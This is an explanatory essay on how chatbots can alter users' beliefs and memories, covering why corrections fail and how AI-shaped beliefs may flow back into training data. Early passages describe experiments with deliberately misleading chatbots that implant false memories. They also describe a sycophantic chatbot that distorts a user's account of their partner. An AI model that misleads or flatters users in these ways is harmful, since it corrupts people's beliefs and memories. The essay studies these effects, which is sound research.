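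In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article and then either did nothing more, read an honest or misleading summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories of what the article said. The misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than no summary, but Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that this difference could be due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, and they took the memory test straight afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how long the false memories last.

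In both experiments, the researchers set out to mislead people about something that didn't matter to them personally. A sycophantic chatbot might mislead its users by accident. If a user says that their partner joked about their cooking, and the chatbot asks how it felt to be humiliated in front of friends, the user may later remember the joke as crueller than it was. Nobody seems to have tested this with people's memories of their own relationships.

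### Why a correction may not remove the belief

People can hold on to a belief after learning that the evidence for it was invented. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. In 1980 Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross had people read about two firefighters. Some read that the risk-taker was successful and the cautious one was not, and others read the reverse. The researchers then revealed that they had made up both cases. More than half of the effect on people's beliefs about risk-taking and firefighting remained.

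People probably kept the belief because they had thought of explanations for it, such as that brave firefighters rescue people from burning rooms or that careful ones avoid collapsing roofs. These explanations do not depend on the invented cases, so they still support the belief after the cases are discredited. In the BENDING model's terms, the researchers removed one piece of evidence but left the belief's other ties in place. Similarly, a user who has spent weeks noticing signs of disrespect will still have those signs after learning that the chatbot tends to flatter people.

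Corrections can also fail even when people remember and accept them, which is called the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked about details such as the thick smoke, people who had read the correction mentioned the paint and gas about as often as people who had not. In later experiments of this kind, a correction at best halved such references.

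Across a wider range of studies, the remaining influence is much smaller. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies, with 6,527 participants, found that misinformation still had an average effect of *r* = 0.05 after correction, or about 0.1 in Cohen's *d*. So corrections usually work fairly well, but they don't remove all of the influence. They worked less well when people had seen the false claim several times or had waited longer for the correction, as a regular chatbot user might.

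A false explanation is easier to correct when another explanation replaces it. When Johnson and Seifert's correction came with evidence of arson, people relied on the paint and gas much less, since they no longer had to leave the fire unexplained. Similarly, telling the user "your partner has been working nights and forgets everything" would, if true, account for the forgotten dinners, which "your partner does respect you" would leave unexplained.

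Answering the person's own reasons also helps. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested this on people who held conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the killing of Charlie Kirk. Talking with a debunking chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated conversation, and about 6 points compared with a fixed list of information, so the list alone had very little effect.

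Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim. This may be one reason the second conversation in Costello and colleagues' experiments was so effective, since an AI was correcting what an AI had said a few minutes earlier. A chatbot that corrected its own earlier answers might therefore do more good than a fact-checking website, if it still had access to those answers and could recognise the mistake.

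Sometimes a correction has to deal with several beliefs at once. Dartmouth's *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems* (2023) describes research on how Americans updated their beliefs about fraud after the 2020 election, and concludes that it may be better to target the whole system of beliefs than the false belief alone. Someone who is certain that most voters supported their candidate will find fraud a natural explanation for a defeat, however often officials deny it. This is compatible with the weak spread from one belief to another that Coppock and Green found, because a belief can help people explain away evidence against a related belief even if changing one does not automatically change the other.

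People are sometimes right to resist correction. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025) reports the psychologist Stephanie Anglin's finding that people are more willing to revise a belief when the evidence against it is high-quality. Someone who learned from a chatbot that vaccines are safe, and has since connected that belief to others about how researchers test vaccines, should not give it up because of one alarming video.

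### Does it matter where a belief came from?

Suppose a year later the user can defend their view of the partner without mentioning the chatbot. They describe particular incidents, answer objections and admit the evidence against their view. It seems natural to say the belief is now theirs, even if a chatbot suggested it.

The case for this view is that good reasons can make a borrowed belief one's own. A student who learns a proof from a teacher and can reconstruct and defend each step believes the theorem for their own reasons. Hahn (2023) argues in *Individuals, collectives, and individuals in collectives* that communication with others inextricably shapes what people believe. If outside influence alone kept a belief from being someone's own, people would own hardly any of their beliefs. This user can also say in their own terms what they believe and why, whereas Guingrich and colleagues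 worry most about users who cannot.

Being able to defend a belief does not show that a person holds it for the reasons they give. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people about moral principles and current issues, then secretly reversed some of their answers. More than half of the participants went on to argue for the opposite of their original view at least once. Their reasons might have been good, but could not have been why they held the view, because they hadn't held it a few minutes earlier. Guingrich and colleagues similarly warn that people may become less responsive to reasons while still feeling that their beliefs are their own.

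The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a more troubling case in 2000. He had studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction between statements that are true because of their meaning and those that are true because of how the world is. Philosophers who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen could defend his view, but he thought he would be defending the other one if he had gone to Harvard, and this disturbed him. Random assignment had the university's role in the conspiracy experiments, since it determined whether GPT-4o argued for or against a theory.

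Cohen's worry is a good reason to re-examine a belief, but not to give it up. The chatbot someone happened to use, or the university they happened to attend, matters because it determined which arguments they heard. They can partly make up for this by looking for the best case on the other side. If the user hears the partner's account, takes it seriously and still thinks the partner disrespectful, who suggested the idea matters much less. If they would keep the belief whatever the partner said, the reasons they give are probably not why they hold it. Either way, they remain responsible for what they do because of the belief.

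Users are only likely to make this kind of check if they remember that there is something to check, and people often forget where an idea came from. Checking may be easier with a chatbot than with a friend, because the conversation may still be in the user's chat history. The user can then look back and see whether they or the chatbot first described the partner as inconsiderate.

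## Do users' changed beliefs return to the training data?

A belief that a user got from a chatbot could return to the training data through what the user writes online. For example, a chatbot might call a user's partner inconsiderate, and the user might repeat this in a forum post after forgetting where it came from. If a developer later collects that post, the next model will learn from it as an ordinary human opinion, and may call other people's partners inconsiderate when they make similar complaints.

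Beliefs can return to the training data by at least three routes. People publish text, which developers collect for pretraining. They rate answers, which developers use in post-training. They also talk to chatbots, and developers can train on the conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 documents from six chatbot developers and concluded that a developer trains on these conversations unless it explicitly says otherwise. A model's words can also return without changing anyone's mind, if someone publishes a chatbot's text without thinking much about it.

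### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this circle. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and stays dominant despite opposing evidence. In their main example, *N* agents (one AI and *N* − 1 people) estimate an unknown number, such as how many kilograms people lose on a certain diet. Each round has three steps.

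1. Each person makes a new observation, which contains a random error, and averages it with their earlier ones. This average is their private estimate.
2. Each person combines their private estimate with the AI's latest report to form a combined belief.
3. The AI merges everyone's combined beliefs into its next report.

A person's combined belief is

(*p* × private estimate + *λ*₂ × *q* × AI's report) / (*p* + *λ*₂ × *q*).

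Here *p* is the weight of the person's own observations, and this weight grows by the same amount each round. The AI's report has a stated weight of *q*, and *λ*₂ is the person's trust in that weight. Someone with a *λ*₂ of 0.1 gives the report a tenth of its stated weight. The AI's trust in each person, *λ*₁, works the same way.

The user and the AI both count the same evidence twice. For example, a user who has seen a friend lose 5 kg tells the AI about it, then reads a report that partly reflects what they said and takes the report as independent confirmation. The AI then treats the user's greater confidence as new evidence.

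Whether this leads to lock-in depends on (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂, which is how much of the weight in the AI's report comes back to it after passing through all the users once. New observations continue to matter if this value is below 1, because the returning weight shrinks with each pass. Above 1, the weight grows until old evidence overwhelms anything new. The table shows the results for 100 people and one AI (*N* = 101).

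| Trust in each direction (*λ*₁ and *λ*₂) | (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ | One unit of weight after ten trips | Combined beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | Approach the truth |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | Settle on a wrong value |

The paper's notation is confusing because its theorem is stated for *μ̂*, defined as a person's private estimate, while the proof in the appendix is for *ν̂*, the combined belief. The conclusion that the estimate never reaches the truth holds for *ν̂* but not for *μ̂*. The private estimate averages the person's own independent observations, so it approaches the truth however much they trust the AI. People in this model could therefore still find the truth by looking only at their own observations.

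A "false" belief in the model can also be nearly true. With trust of 0.11, the equations imply that the group's final error is typically only 2% to 3% of the error in a single observation, because the errors of 100 people over many early rounds mostly cancel out. Lock-in would do more harm if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction. For example, if the first studies of the diet were all flawed, better studies would arrive after people had almost stopped responding to evidence.

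If trust stays the same, the formula makes lock-in more likely as the population grows. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, and the same may be true of the AI. If it divides a fixed amount of trust among all its users, doubling their number halves *λ*₁, and the product stays the same.

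### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the feedback loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions on one of four topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority that read the group's opinions and reported its own. After up to 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics were near one end of the scale.

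The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the authority as an expert, limited each opinion to fewer than ten words, and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to say "it's a complex issue". The simulated people also received no new evidence, so nothing outside the group could correct them. The simulation shows that opinions can converge through an authority that only repeats the group's views, but it provides little evidence about whether real people would go to extremes.

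To get evidence about real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They arranged the concepts from these conversations in a tree of related ideas and measured how widely the concepts in users' messages spread across the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

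The site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on three dates in the analysis, and each time the trend in diversity turned downwards. But over the whole period, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Results also varied with the measure of diversity. On one alternative measure, the trend turned upwards after the last GPT-3.5 switch, though the change was not quite significant. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the result was significant on only two.

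These results suggest but don't show that the new versions caused the declines. Nobody randomly assigned users to versions, and other things may have changed at about the same time. A new version might be better at certain tasks and so attract different questions. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

The measure also tracks the topics people write about rather than their opinions, and a thousand people who all ask about abortion may disagree completely. The analysis did not check whether the newer versions had learned from beliefs that older versions had changed, so it did not test the full feedback loop.

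### Evidence for each link

AI-written text is now common on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

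Other estimates differ. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. They counted the pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, put the share at about 35% of new websites by mid-2025. AI's share of new pages may have grown more slowly since. Visokay and colleagues cite figures from the firm Graphite showing that AI's share of new English articles stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. AI's share of all pages can still rise as new pages accumulate.

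More AI text could narrow the range of ideas the next model learns from. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were. They found no significant decline in factual accuracy as AI text spread. However, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, this test covered only about 250 websites and could detect only clearly refutable claims. It would therefore have missed accounts that were true but one-sided.

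None of these figures measures how many people believe what the AI-written pages say. Evidence that people pick something up from models comes from speech, where they can't paste in a chatbot's text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). About 12 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve", a favourite word of early GPT models, 44% more often than would be expected from earlier trends in comparable words.

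The researchers also had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When the players later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. This test came only a few minutes after the game.

People adopt words much more easily than beliefs, and they do not always keep using even the words. Use of "delve" later fell below its expected level, around the time people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and newer models replaced GPT-3.5. Other words that language models favour, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed common.

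Models also change the views that people put in writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Essays that took neither side were 68.9% more common among heavy users of the model than among people without access. Light users' essays resembled those written without it. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. Heavy users also said their essays sounded less like them, which suggests that some of the neutral essays did not express what their writers thought. A later model trained on those essays would still learn the neutral view.

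A second test avoided self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, and had three models revise them using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models made larger changes that all moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. Some of the models' revisions changed an essay's conclusion even when the researchers had asked only for grammar corrections.

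How much public writing passes through a model depends partly on whether websites offer AI writing tools. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared countries where Change.org had introduced an AI drafting tool with Australia, which did not have it yet. By December 2023, a detector classified 67.9% of petitions as AI-generated where the tool was available and 27.7% in Australia.

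Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, extracted 70 million claims from the answers of 27 models to questions on 155 topics, and found that the variety of claims had grown substantially over three years. However, every model still offered less variety than the top 40 Google results on the same topic. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) also found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. The growth in variety is evidence against rapid lock-in, because newer models should offer a smaller range of claims than older ones if the circle were already narrowing what models say. But better training could be hiding some narrowing caused by the data.

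Some evidence supports each link, but nobody seems to have followed a belief from training data through a model to its users and back into training data. Researchers could test this with a harmless, little-known fact. A chatbot would mention the fact to a random half of its users, and both halves would later write about the subject without AI. The researchers would then train one small model on each half's writing and test both models on the fact. If only the model trained on the first half's writing gave the fact correctly, the belief would have returned to the training data through people.

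### What works against lock-in

In the model by Qiu and colleagues, independent evidence corrects the group only while the echoes are fading. Real AI systems can also learn from sources other than their users' opinions. For instance, a program that checks a mathematical proof gives the same result whatever people believe. Human fact-checkers can also bring in outside evidence if they consult original documents or measurements, but a fact-checker who relies on a chatbot-written page may only be counting the same evidence again. If the question is whether someone's partner is inconsiderate, a language model has little to learn from except other people's judgements.

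Developers can filter AI text out of their training data, or favour sites that contain less of it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the web's most central sites contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected ones. But a filter detects AI text by its style, so it would miss the forum post about the inconsiderate partner, which a person wrote even though the idea came from a chatbot.

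Another approach is to teach models to recognise repetition. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to ignore reports that only repeat an earlier observation. After eight repetitions, these models' answers drifted about 90% less than those of models with ordinary training, and the trained models still responded to new evidence. However, the reports were artificial, and each included the source of its information. People who write online seldom say where their information came from, and may not remember.

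The speed of retraining may also matter. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analysed a model in which people receive evidence once, then learn from each other and from an AI that trains on their beliefs. In this model, a developer who doesn't know exactly who influences whom can still choose training data that reliably brings people closer to the truth if the AI updates slowly. If it updates too quickly, it mostly learns beliefs that it has just shaped, and no choice of data reliably helps.

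In the same analysis, separate AIs that each learned from people informed about a particular topic always improved beliefs, and replacing them with a single general AI worsened beliefs about at least one topic. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also treats variety among models as a protection. Competition between companies may not provide that variety. The three models that pushed the students' essays in the same direction came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and developers train their models on much of the same web text.

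Users can also break the loop by trusting the AI less. In the example with trust of 0.11 in each direction, if users lowered theirs to 0.08 and the AI's stayed the same, the product would fall from 1.21 to 0.88 and the group would approach the truth. Each user would lose some useful information, because the AI's report also contains what the other 99 people have seen. Ideally, each would discount only the part that came from them, but the report doesn't show which part that is.
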